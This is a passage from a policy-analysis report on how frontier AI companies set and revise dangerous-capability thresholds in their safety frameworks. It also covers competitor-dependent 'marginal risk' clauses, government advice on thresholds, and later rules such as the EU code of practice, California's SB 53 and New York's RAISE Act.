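xAI doesn't explain in the sections on thresholds why it dropped the sample scores. Existing AI models had already exceeded them on four of the six misuse tests. xAI may have realised that its next model would fail, or decided that multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to danger. It promised to add more thresholds, and revised the framework in December 2025 and June 2026. The June version, xAI (2026), treats offensive cybersecurity and harmful manipulation as separate areas of risk.

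### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In its second framework, from April 2025, OpenAI dropped its thresholds for persuasion and for nuclear and radiological weapons, though it announced other measures against persuasion. OpenAI restored some of this coverage in its separate governance framework, which has risk tiers for manipulation and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The High threshold for biological weapons stayed roughly the same, since both versions describe a novice with basic scientific training.

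Google DeepMind mostly added thresholds, including one for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. But it also made its weapons threshold harder to reach. In 2024, significant help for a non-expert was enough. By November 2025, the help also had to cause severe additional harm. In April 2026, the company added a lower threshold, which restored some of the earlier warning. Meta also extended its framework in 2026, adding a section on loss of control.

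In these revisions, companies have added thresholds for manipulation, sabotage and loss of control, and removed or loosened others.

### When the standard depends on rivals

A company can also weaken a threshold without changing it, by requiring less when a model crosses it. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had adopted clauses on competitors that work this way. The clauses rely on a "marginal risk" test, in which a company considers only the risk it adds beyond the risk other companies' models already pose.

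Suppose two companies, Larch and Rowan, sell equally capable models and both filter out dangerous biology questions. The yearly chance of a major attack is 1%. If one company removes its filter, attackers switch to its model and the chance rises to 5%. If both do, it rises to 6%. Each company allows itself to remove a safeguard if doing so raises the chance of an attack by no more than two percentage points.

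Neither company is allowed to remove its filter first, because that would add four percentage points to the risk. But suppose Rowan wrongly believes that Larch is about to remove its filter. Rowan expects the risk to be 5% anyway, so it counts only one extra point and removes its own filter. Larch sees this, makes the same calculation and removes its filter too. Neither then has a reason to go back, since restoring one filter would reduce the risk by only one point. The risk is now 6%, six times as high as before, even though both companies passed the test.

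Anthropic's clause has broadened over time. Williams and Freund report that the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, the company could loosen them if a rival's poorly protected model was at or near a threshold and posed a serious risk to the world.

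Before Version 3.0, Anthropic promised strong safeguards and reserved the right to lower them. It now promises more modest ones and will go further if it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are equally careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions are met, and this uncertainty now favours the looser standard instead of the stricter one, as it did under the old policy.

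The companies defend these clauses by arguing that acting alone may achieve very little. Once Larch has removed its filter, Rowan's filter reduces the risk by only one percentage point and may drive away customers. Anthropic goes further and argues that a careful company could make the world less safe by pausing, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen".

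Williams and Freund add that a promise to pause can backfire. If crossing a threshold is very expensive, the company has a reason to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it. They would rather a company admit that it may proceed than leave in place a promise it won't honor.

The marginal risk test wrongly treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. In the example, Larch removes its filter because Rowan removed its own. A company that keeps to its thresholds may also influence others. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signalled danger and might have prompted collective action. They also worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use its change as an excuse to weaken their own.

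This dispute resurfaced in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that companies at the frontier have more influence on industry standards.

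Dependence on rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and get approval from both its board and the Trust. These requirements make it harder to lower standards quietly, though the company still makes the comparison itself.

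On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). That month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The pause suggests that Anthropic sees some value in acting first. But a company can choose to end a voluntary pause, and it can still use new models internally while their general release is paused.

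### Correction or escape?

A company can improve a threshold by revising it after learning that a capability is less dangerous than it thought, or that the threshold's wording misses the real danger. It can also revise a threshold only to avoid the consequences of crossing it. The published text can look the same in both cases, so outsiders need other evidence to tell them apart.

Timing is the most obvious clue to whether a company changed a threshold to avoid crossing it. That motive is unlikely if the change came long before any model approached the threshold, but a change made after worrying test results deserves suspicion. Dated drafts could show that the company had planned the change before it saw the results.

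The company's stated reason for moving a threshold also matters. A correction should rest on evidence about the danger, and would make sense even if no model were near the threshold. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind when it stopped treating early self-replication as a trigger in 2024, but its changelog gives only the conclusion, without evidence. Safeguards may be costly and tests may be difficult, but neither shows that the original threshold was in the wrong place.

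A company that changes a threshold could best show the effect of the change by testing its next model against both the old and new versions and publishing both results. If the model crossed only the old threshold, readers would know that the change had affected the outcome. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes part of the way by describing the changes to two thresholds before it assesses the models.

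Anthropic had little to gain immediately from removing its lower AI research threshold, though the timing looks suspicious. A model was close to the threshold, and the removal ended a promise to make a full case that a model that reached it was safe. But Anthropic had already introduced the required security in May 2025, and it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. The greater loss was the early warning that the threshold would have given about later models.

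Anthropic's narrowing of the remaining threshold in July looks more like a correction. Anthropic based its explanation on the danger, which is that AI progress keeps accelerating. It could have changed the wording again to avoid crossing the threshold, but it announced in November that it had met the narrower version, and on 2 December it still listed the July version as current.

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic openly weakened its promise to pause. It restructured the policy "before we reach these higher levels" because it doubted that it could provide the required safeguards alone. It pointed out that the highest security standard in a study by RAND, a research institute, was "currently not possible". It did not argue that the danger was smaller than it had thought, so the change was not a correction.

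Anthropic thus gave its reasons in public, as it had promised in Seoul. But in Commitment IV it had also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's own promise to pause had always been conditional because of its clause on competitors. Commitment IV has no such clause, so the new policy is consistent with it only if Anthropic treats the Seoul promise, too, as an approach that "may evolve".

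## Did home governments help to set the thresholds?

Commitment II recommends that companies take advice on their thresholds, including from their home governments where appropriate. The American government has agreements to test models from five signatories, but there is hardly any public evidence that it or any other home government advised a company on where to set a threshold.

### Four kinds of involvement

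Suppose an invented company, Alder, drafts a threshold that a model would cross if it could help a science graduate make a known virus. Alder's home government could be involved in four ways.

| Kind of involvement | What happens | Relevant commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Officials tell Alder that its threshold is too high, because a model that helps only experts is already dangerous | II |
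| Testing | Officials test Alder's model to see whether it can help a graduate | I |
| Notice | Alder tells officials that its model has crossed the threshold | VII |
| General guidance | Officials publish a guide to biological risks for all developers | V |

Of the four, only advice is the kind of input that Commitment II describes, though the other three can also affect a threshold. If government testers found that the model made it easy to complete the hardest step in producing a virus, Alder might lower its threshold. But Alder could also work with testers for years without asking them whether its threshold was set at the right level.

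### The United States

Most signatories are headquartered in the United States, so American officials had the most companies to advise. The government's AI testing centre is part of NIST, the national standards agency. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, the centre signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and work with the companies on ways to evaluate capabilities and reduce risks. Together with its British counterpart, it planned to suggest safety improvements to the models.

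The joint research comes closest to advice on thresholds, because a company that learns a better way to measure a danger may reconsider how much of it to allow. But the suggested improvements were to the models themselves, which would better describe telling OpenAI that a filter let through too many dangerous answers than telling it to lower its High threshold.

Anthropic and OpenAI had also published their first thresholds in 2023, before either of the 2024 agreements existed. American advice could still have influenced their later revisions, but Anthropic did not cite government advice among its reasons for its main changes. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which had not yet published their first frameworks, were not part of the agreements.

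President Trump took office in January 2025, about three weeks before the Paris summit, and rescinded the Biden executive order that the agreements built on. His administration later renamed the institute CAISI. The testing continued, and in May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs [memoranda of understanding]" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

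That month CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed. In early 2024, by contrast, Google gave British testers a version of Gemini with its safety training and filters in place, according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*.

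CAISI can therefore measure what a model can do, which is what most capability thresholds describe. The agreements also provide for testing in classified settings, where officials can use weapons information that they could not publish. But the announcement does not mention company thresholds. It lists information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear view of international AI competition among the agreements' purposes. CAISI is also responsible for helping to develop "best practice", which could include advice on thresholds, but NIST does not say whether CAISI has given any.

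The centre, by November 2026 called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has since become more political in its position. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that month that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A company that wanted purely technical advice on its thresholds would have reason to care who these officials answered to.

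In July 2024 NIST also published draft guidance on the risk that people will misuse advanced models, but the guidance was for developers in general and wasn't advice on a particular company's threshold. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. This also differs from advice on a threshold, and Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer has a nuclear threshold that such tests could inform.

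Anthropic also promised, in version 2.2 of its policy, to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the second level of protection. Google DeepMind was less definite in 2024, when it was "exploring internal policies" for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" after a model reached an evaluation threshold. Such notice comes too late to influence the threshold that triggers it, though officials might use it to argue for a different threshold next time.

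### Canada, France, South Korea, the UAE and China

The governments of Canada, France and South Korea had specialists whom their companies could have consulted. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reported that AI safety institutes from all three countries helped to form an international network in November 2024. This does not show that Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver or Samsung asked for their advice.

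The published documents of companies in Canada, South Korea and France give little reason to think that officials influenced any threshold. Cohere in Canada and Naver in South Korea published frameworks without capability thresholds, and Mistral AI in France had published no framework by December 2025. METR (2025) described Samsung's document as similar to a safety framework but left it out of its comparison.

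The United Arab Emirates is home to G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, but only G42 has published a framework. SaferAI helped with that framework, but this does not show whether the Emirati government was also involved.

None of the three Chinese signatories is on METR's list of companies with published frameworks. Two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the week before the Paris summit, according to MLex, so they had almost no time to consult anyone before the deadline for publishing a framework.

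The Chinese government is nevertheless closely involved with AI companies through general rules and testing. Since 2023, companies offering services to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. These assessments mainly cover issues such as political content, discrimination and individual rights, and do not require a company to decide when a catastrophic risk becomes intolerable.

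A government-affiliated institute has also tested models for cyber risk, which many company thresholds cover. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes how the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high-risk. One concern was how often people without professional skills produced complete attack code. A company could base a cyber threshold on that measure, but Zhipu had published no threshold to compare the results with.

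The paper recommends that Chinese regulators require developers to have policies with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Officials could then comment on the thresholds as part of their ordinary oversight. The existing assessments let officials reject a model, which is a stronger power than giving advice, but officials can't use them to advise on thresholds that a company hasn't written yet.

The British government did much to get companies to discuss their thresholds, although it is not the home government of any of the twenty companies on its list. Most notably, it organised a conference where companies could show their draft frameworks to outsiders.

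### What the safety frameworks disclose

One of SaferAI's criteria was whether a company seeks outside guidance when deciding how much risk to accept. Stelling and colleagues found that the twelve companies scored "almost universally 0%" on this criterion. They name Google DeepMind as the exception, with 10%, the score for barely acknowledging a subject.

Google DeepMind received its 10% for saying that "relevant high-quality research" and "information shared through industry forums" informed its thresholds. Neither phrase describes advice from a government. A company can read research without asking the researchers whether a threshold is sensible, and an industry forum may consist largely of companies with similar interests.

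SaferAI's criterion covers guidance from anyone outside the company, not only governments, so the fact that nearly all the scores are zero is fairly strong evidence about what the frameworks disclose. But the criterion concerns risk tolerance, whereas Commitment II asks for input on thresholds. A company might ask officials which steps in making a biological weapon are hardest, and use the answer to write a capability threshold, without asking how many deaths it should be prepared to risk.

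Some of the nearest statements come from Anthropic, which promised in the policy that SaferAI assessed to seek outside input "in the process of developing and conducting capability and safeguards assessments". This mainly concerns how to test a model and its safeguards. An outsider who helps design a test may affect which models count as crossing a threshold without having any say in the threshold itself.

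Anthropic also kept a more detailed list of weapons capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that the company shared this list only with selected organisations, such as "the AI Safety Institute" and the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic said in the same policy that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

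Sharing the list gave officials a good opportunity to advise Anthropic. They might have replied that one capability belonged on the list or that another was already common knowledge, and Anthropic could have used the reply to decide when a model needed more protection. But sending information to officials comes under Commitment VII, and there is no public evidence of how they responded. The institute's name also doesn't make clear whether it was the American or the British one, and only the American institute belonged to Anthropic's home government.

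None of the twelve frameworks appears to credit a government with advice on where to put a threshold.

### The San Francisco conference

In November 2024, less than three months before the Paris deadline, the British AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI held a conference in the San Francisco area for companies that had signed in Seoul. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* described a day and a half of workshops and discussions to help companies develop their safety frameworks.

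The organisers used the call for submissions in the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* to ask how companies defined their thresholds, how anyone could check that those thresholds were adequate, and whether thresholds should depend only on what a model can do. They also asked, "Who should set thresholds and why?"

They invited companies to present draft frameworks, or parts of them, for feedback. If an official commented on a draft threshold there, that would have been the kind of input Commitment II recommends, and the company could still have used it. None of the published documents records whether this happened.

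The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (September 2024) to a freedom-of-information request listed signatories' employees as the conference's primary audience and specialist researchers as its secondary one. AISI planned to send only a few of its own staff.

Ten days later, a second *Response* (2024) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology named more than 40 organisations whose researchers were invited. Three of the organisations were American government bodies, namely the US AI Safety Institute, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The nuclear regulator had decades of experience with limits on acceptable risk, so it could have given companies useful advice even if its officials knew little about AI.

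The list also included the EU AI Office and several British public bodies, but no government body from Canada, France, South Korea, the UAE or China. Researchers at a Canadian institute and an Emirati university were invited, but they did not represent their governments. The organisers had room for about 90 people and could still add names, so the list is not a complete record of who came.

Officials from several of the missing countries were nearby for a meeting of the network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. They might have spoken to companies informally, although the two meetings had separate invitations and agendas.

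The organisers planned to publish lightly edited proceedings with most of the submissions. No proceedings appear to have been published, so the public has the questions put to the participants but not their answers.

### Advisers outside government

Non-government bodies have been more open about their influence. SaferAI disclosed that it worked on G42's framework but didn't say whether it helped to set the thresholds. If it did, G42 followed the general recommendation to seek input from trusted actors, even if it never consulted the Emirati government.

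The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has worked with both companies and governments. GovAI said in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that leading companies had drawn on its research and expertise for their voluntary frameworks, but it did not name the companies or describe any changes they had made. It also planned new research on how developers should set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which could give companies better evidence than the general impressions many had relied on.

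Chinese companies can draw on a more complete model. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework that other developers could adopt. It has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. One red line concerns models that make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents, and the framework names tests for this ability. The three Chinese signatories could use the framework as a starting point, but it is general guidance and cannot replace advice on their own models.

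American companies have similar guidance from their industry body. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains the advantages and drawbacks of several types of threshold. The Forum can help companies learn from one another, but its members are AI companies, so its advice is not independent, as advice from a government or outside researcher might be.

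These bodies can supply some of the expertise that companies lack, but they have neither a government's knowledge of terrorist groups nor its legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Little advice, or private advice?

The lack of evidence that governments helped to set thresholds may mean that companies received little advice, or that they received it in private.

Discussions about weapons would naturally be private. An official who knows why a terrorist group failed to make a nerve agent might explain it to a company's security staff but not publish it. Companies may also want to discuss an unreleased model without revealing its abilities to competitors.

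The American government has also kept its own AI threshold secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that created a classified threshold for models' cyber capabilities. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August. Officials might well also keep secret any comments they make on a company's threshold.

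A low score for outside guidance does not prove that a company worked alone. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, but when it scored companies on seeking guidance on risk tolerance, it named only Google DeepMind as an exception to the zeros. The help may have concerned parts of the framework other than risk tolerance, or G42 may not have described it in a way that earned credit.

A company can keep officials' advice secret and still disclose that it consulted them. Saying that it had discussed its biological threshold with the Department of Energy, for example, would reveal nothing useful to a terrorist. Under Commitment VIII, companies promised to explain how outsiders help to assess whether their frameworks are adequate. Advice on a threshold would often involve such an assessment, so a company that took advice and never mentioned it may have broken that promise.

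Companies would also have had good reason to publicise such advice, because a government's help would make a threshold look less self-serving. Both sides were happy to announce their testing agreements. Officials might have been more reluctant to publicise advice on thresholds, because they could share the blame if a model they had considered safe enough later contributed to a disaster. But if detailed consultation had been common, at least one company or government would probably have mentioned it.

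The dates also suggest that governments gave little advice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose their first thresholds before the Seoul summit. When other companies started afterwards, the government institutes were new and had limited time to help. In its call for submissions to the November conference, AISI was still asking what opportunities outsiders had to contribute to safety frameworks.

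The two explanations can both be partly true. Most companies probably wrote their thresholds with little or no advice from their home governments, while a few, most likely including Anthropic, discussed particular weapons capabilities with officials in private. Several kinds of document could confirm or disprove this:

- The full testing agreements would show whether officials had agreed to comment on thresholds or only to test models.
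- Dated drafts of a company's framework, together with officials' comments, would show whether it had changed a threshold after receiving advice.
- The conference submissions and notes would show which companies had presented draft thresholds and how officials had responded.
- Correspondence about Anthropic's list of weapons capabilities would show whether officials had suggested changes or merely received it.

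Drafts of the thresholds and government comments on them would be the most useful evidence, because an agreement to give advice does not prove that anyone gave it. Even if a draft changed after a meeting with the government, that alone would not show that the government caused the change, since the company might already have planned it.

Freedom-of-information requests might produce some of these documents. The British technology department answered the first request about the conference within a week, but withheld guests' names as personal data. A request for officials' comments on a draft threshold would probably meet stronger objections, based on commercial confidentiality or national security. Companies could provide much of the missing information more easily by listing, beside each threshold in their frameworks, which bodies they consulted and when.

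## Have governments set common thresholds of their own?

By early December 2026, no government had published a threshold for intolerable risk that applied to every company. At the AI Seoul Summit, the day after the companies signed their commitments, ministers planned to work on shared thresholds, but they had none by the deadline they chose. Laws in Europe, California and New York require each large developer to set its own thresholds. The US government has one threshold, for models' cyber capabilities, but keeps it secret.

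### What the ministers planned

In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries said they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The 27 countries included the home country of every company that signed the Seoul commitments, except the Chinese ones.

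These words are weaker than the word "will" in the companies' commitments. A plan to collaborate can fail without anyone breaking a promise. Even if the plan had fully succeeded, it would only have produced proposals, which no government had promised to adopt. The ministers did not say who would write the proposals or who would consider them.

Their two examples of dangerous capabilities are helping non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. Both resemble the capability thresholds that companies use, but neither specifies a level. To turn the first into a threshold, a government would still have to decide how much help was meaningful, and to whom. The examples do not include cyberattacks, for which most company frameworks now have a threshold.

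The ministers' aim also differed slightly from that of the companies' thresholds. Commitment II concerns risks that would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, whereas the ministers wanted to know when risks would be severe. If governments had agreed, for example, that a model poses a severe risk once it can guide a science graduate through making a known virus, every company would have known which models needed protection. But governments would still not have decided how good the protection had to be, or how much risk could remain after it.

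Official and press accounts again made the plan sound firmer. The UK Government announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* described thresholds at which risks would be "unacceptable", a judgement the ministers had avoided.

### What happened before the Paris summit

In July 2024, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, citing the Seoul agreements as one of the reasons. The organisers later extended the deadline for comments from 10 September to 1 October.

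The organisers asked whether thresholds based on computing power were appropriate and what other kinds would be useful. They also asked how governments or companies could set specific thresholds and measure real systems against them, and what should be required of a system that exceeded one. These were sensible opening questions, but the organisers did not offer a draft threshold for people to criticise. They said the answers would inform further research and help policymakers and industry, but did not mention preparing proposals for ministers.

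The OECD notice also pointed out that the companies' promises were unenforceable and that some people thought they were not enough to prevent very serious harm. A survey of experts ran alongside the consultation, but its results appeared six months after the Paris summit.

At the summit in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held their panel on thresholds. It included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, as well as experts from the Frontier Model Forum, Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI, the EU AI Office and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

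According to the OECD's account, the panel raised several problems with setting a common threshold. Several participants found it hard to translate between kinds of threshold, for example to work out which test result corresponds to a given level of risk. Some warned against applying one standard to every danger, because the evidence differs. Cybercrime has a long record that researchers can study, while models that act autonomously in dangerous ways are new. Participants also warned that an expert group might overlook risks outside its members' fields.

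They agreed that thresholds involve value judgements, and that a precise probability can hide this. Someone has to decide that a risk of one in a million is low enough, even though the number looks like a scientific finding.

The account ends with open questions about how to measure each type of threshold, how to build consensus and what to do when a model crosses one. It says the discussions in Paris "started this urgent process" of involving governments, companies and the public. Under the Seoul plan, the proposals were due by the time of those discussions.

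The Paris summit's main political text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, contains no thresholds. It notes the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits and covers subjects such as access to AI, jobs and energy use. The United States, where most of the companies are based, and the United Kingdom, which had done the most to promote thresholds, did not sign it, so even a common threshold in it would have meant little.

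The declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, has no thresholds for severe risk either. It refers to voluntary, industry-led measures on security.

A month before the New Delhi summit, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the existing thresholds with the ministers' goal and found that "no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds" had been published. It described government thresholds as vague or high-level, and said company thresholds were typically not based on specific accounts of how an attack would happen.

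No later agreement between governments appears to have set common thresholds. In November 2026, an American proposal for government-set hazard levels still described AI as having "no common measuring stick".

### Who sets the thresholds under later rules?

Governments have agreed more readily on which models to regulate. The European Union uses 10^25 training operations as a guide. California and New York use 10^26. So does South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. These numbers apply to every company, but they determine which developers have extra duties, not which models are too dangerous to release.

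The table shows who decides how dangerous a model may become under each of the later rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who sets the thresholds for dangerous models? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use, but voluntary to sign | Each company, supervised by the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Each company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Each company |
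| US cyber threshold | Classified | The federal government |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with control standards due by 31 January 2027 | Each company, unless the new standards change this |
| Standards body of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned | Companies, possibly together |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House of Representatives | Each company, subject to an outside verifier |
| Federal hazard levels | Proposal | Federal agencies |

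### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models, but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, describes one way to comply.

Under Measure 4.1 of the code, each company defines "systemic risk tiers" for the dangers it has identified. The company must define these thresholds by what a model can do, though it may add other measures such as an estimate of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company also explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why this method works.

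Suppose a model reaches a company's first tier if it helps science graduates complete half the steps in making a known virus, and the second if it helps them complete every step. Once a model reaches the second tier, the company needs a third. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests miss some of the model's abilities or its safeguards fail. For example, if a model completes 45% of the steps in a test that often underestimates models, the company might have to treat it as having reached the first tier.

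These rules are stricter than the Seoul text in several ways. The Seoul footnote only recommends that thresholds be assessable and does not mention a safety margin. The code also requires companies to always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A company that follows the code can't leave out cyberattacks, as Anthropic's voluntary policy does, or manipulation, as OpenAI's does.

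But the company still chooses where each tier begins. Two companies could set very different tiers for biological weapons and both follow the code if they justified their choices well enough. The code also requires a company to say whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model, and if so by what process. As under the Seoul commitments, the company may answer that outsiders have no influence.

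The European Commission can still influence the thresholds companies set. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, demand safety measures, restrict a model's sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it thought a company's risk tier was far too lax, it could argue that the company had failed to reduce a systemic risk as the AI Act requires. A few such decisions might gradually produce a common minimum.

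For now, the code adds oversight of company thresholds but doesn't replace them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

### Definitions of catastrophe in California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A large developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

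The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. This wording implies that the thresholds are the developer's own.

The law does contain numbers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

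- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

These numbers measure the size of a disaster, but a threshold for a model has to specify what the model can do or how likely it is to cause such a disaster. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 60 people from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. The attack would be large enough to count as a catastrophe under the law, but the law does not set a limit on how much a model may raise the chance of one. A court might decide that an extra chance of one in 1,000 is a "material" risk, but even then the law would not forbid the model's release. It would require the developer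 to describe how it assesses and reduces the risk.

The definition still has some influence on thresholds. A company that had considered only disasters with thousands of deaths, as in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, has to consider smaller ones in the framework it publishes for California. The common definition also makes companies easier to compare, because they all have to address the same kinds of disaster.

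California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the developer's own framework. A voluntary promise therefore becomes a legal duty once the developer includes it in the framework, and developers who promise more risk more fines.

Two hypothetical developers, Hazel and Maple, have equally capable models. Hazel's framework states that it will not release any model that can guide a graduate through making a known virus. Maple's states that senior managers will review such a model before release. Both models turn out to have this ability, and both companies release them, Maple after its managers' review. Only Hazel has broken the law, although the two models pose the same danger to the public.

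Lawyers at a company in Hazel's position would have good reason to suggest softer wording next time. SB 53 makes this harder to do quietly, because a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But it can raise a threshold without anyone's approval, even if the state finds the justification unconvincing.

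The $1 million fine is also small for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue limit, and a smaller share for larger companies. The publicity from a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, might matter more.

By January 2027, and every year after that, California's technology department must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. Changing them could affect which companies need thresholds, but not how strict the thresholds are. Other governments may still copy California. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

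### The limit that New York removed

New York came closer to setting a limit on risk. Its RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

Unlike under California's law, Maple could have followed its own framework perfectly and still broken the law under the original New York text, if a court found that releasing the model was unreasonably risky. This limit would have applied to every large developer, but it would have been vague, since nobody could have known beforehand exactly which capabilities made a risk unreasonable. Courts might have clarified this over time, but mostly after a company had released a model or a disaster had happened.

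Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's. The amended law dropped the prohibition. From January 2027, large developers must publish a framework describing their own thresholds, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

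In California, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, compared state bills with the EU's rules and companies' own frameworks up to June 2026. It found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" had become law.

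Legislators thus modeled the laws on the companies' practice. This made the laws easier to pass and the duties realistic, since large developers already had thresholds of some kind. But such laws will not correct a threshold that the companies have all set too high.

### A secret threshold and a voluntary accord

The US government has set only one threshold, a cyber threshold from June 2026, and it is classified. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in mid-October.

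In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls this formally voluntary arrangement a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. He lists unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The last question also matters for the Seoul commitments, because a company may choose a foreign government as a trusted actor. If an American company could no longer share its models with British testers, it would lose some of the best-informed outside advice.

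Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a precise description of what a model must do to worry the National Security Agency might help an attacker. But secrecy also prevents the public from knowing whether the government's threshold is stricter than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's, or whether a company has to do anything besides submit a model for testing. Other governments can't adopt the threshold because they aren't allowed to read it. The American threshold may therefore affect particular releases, but it isn't the shared threshold that ministers had in mind in Seoul, and companies still need their own thresholds for biological weapons and loss of control.

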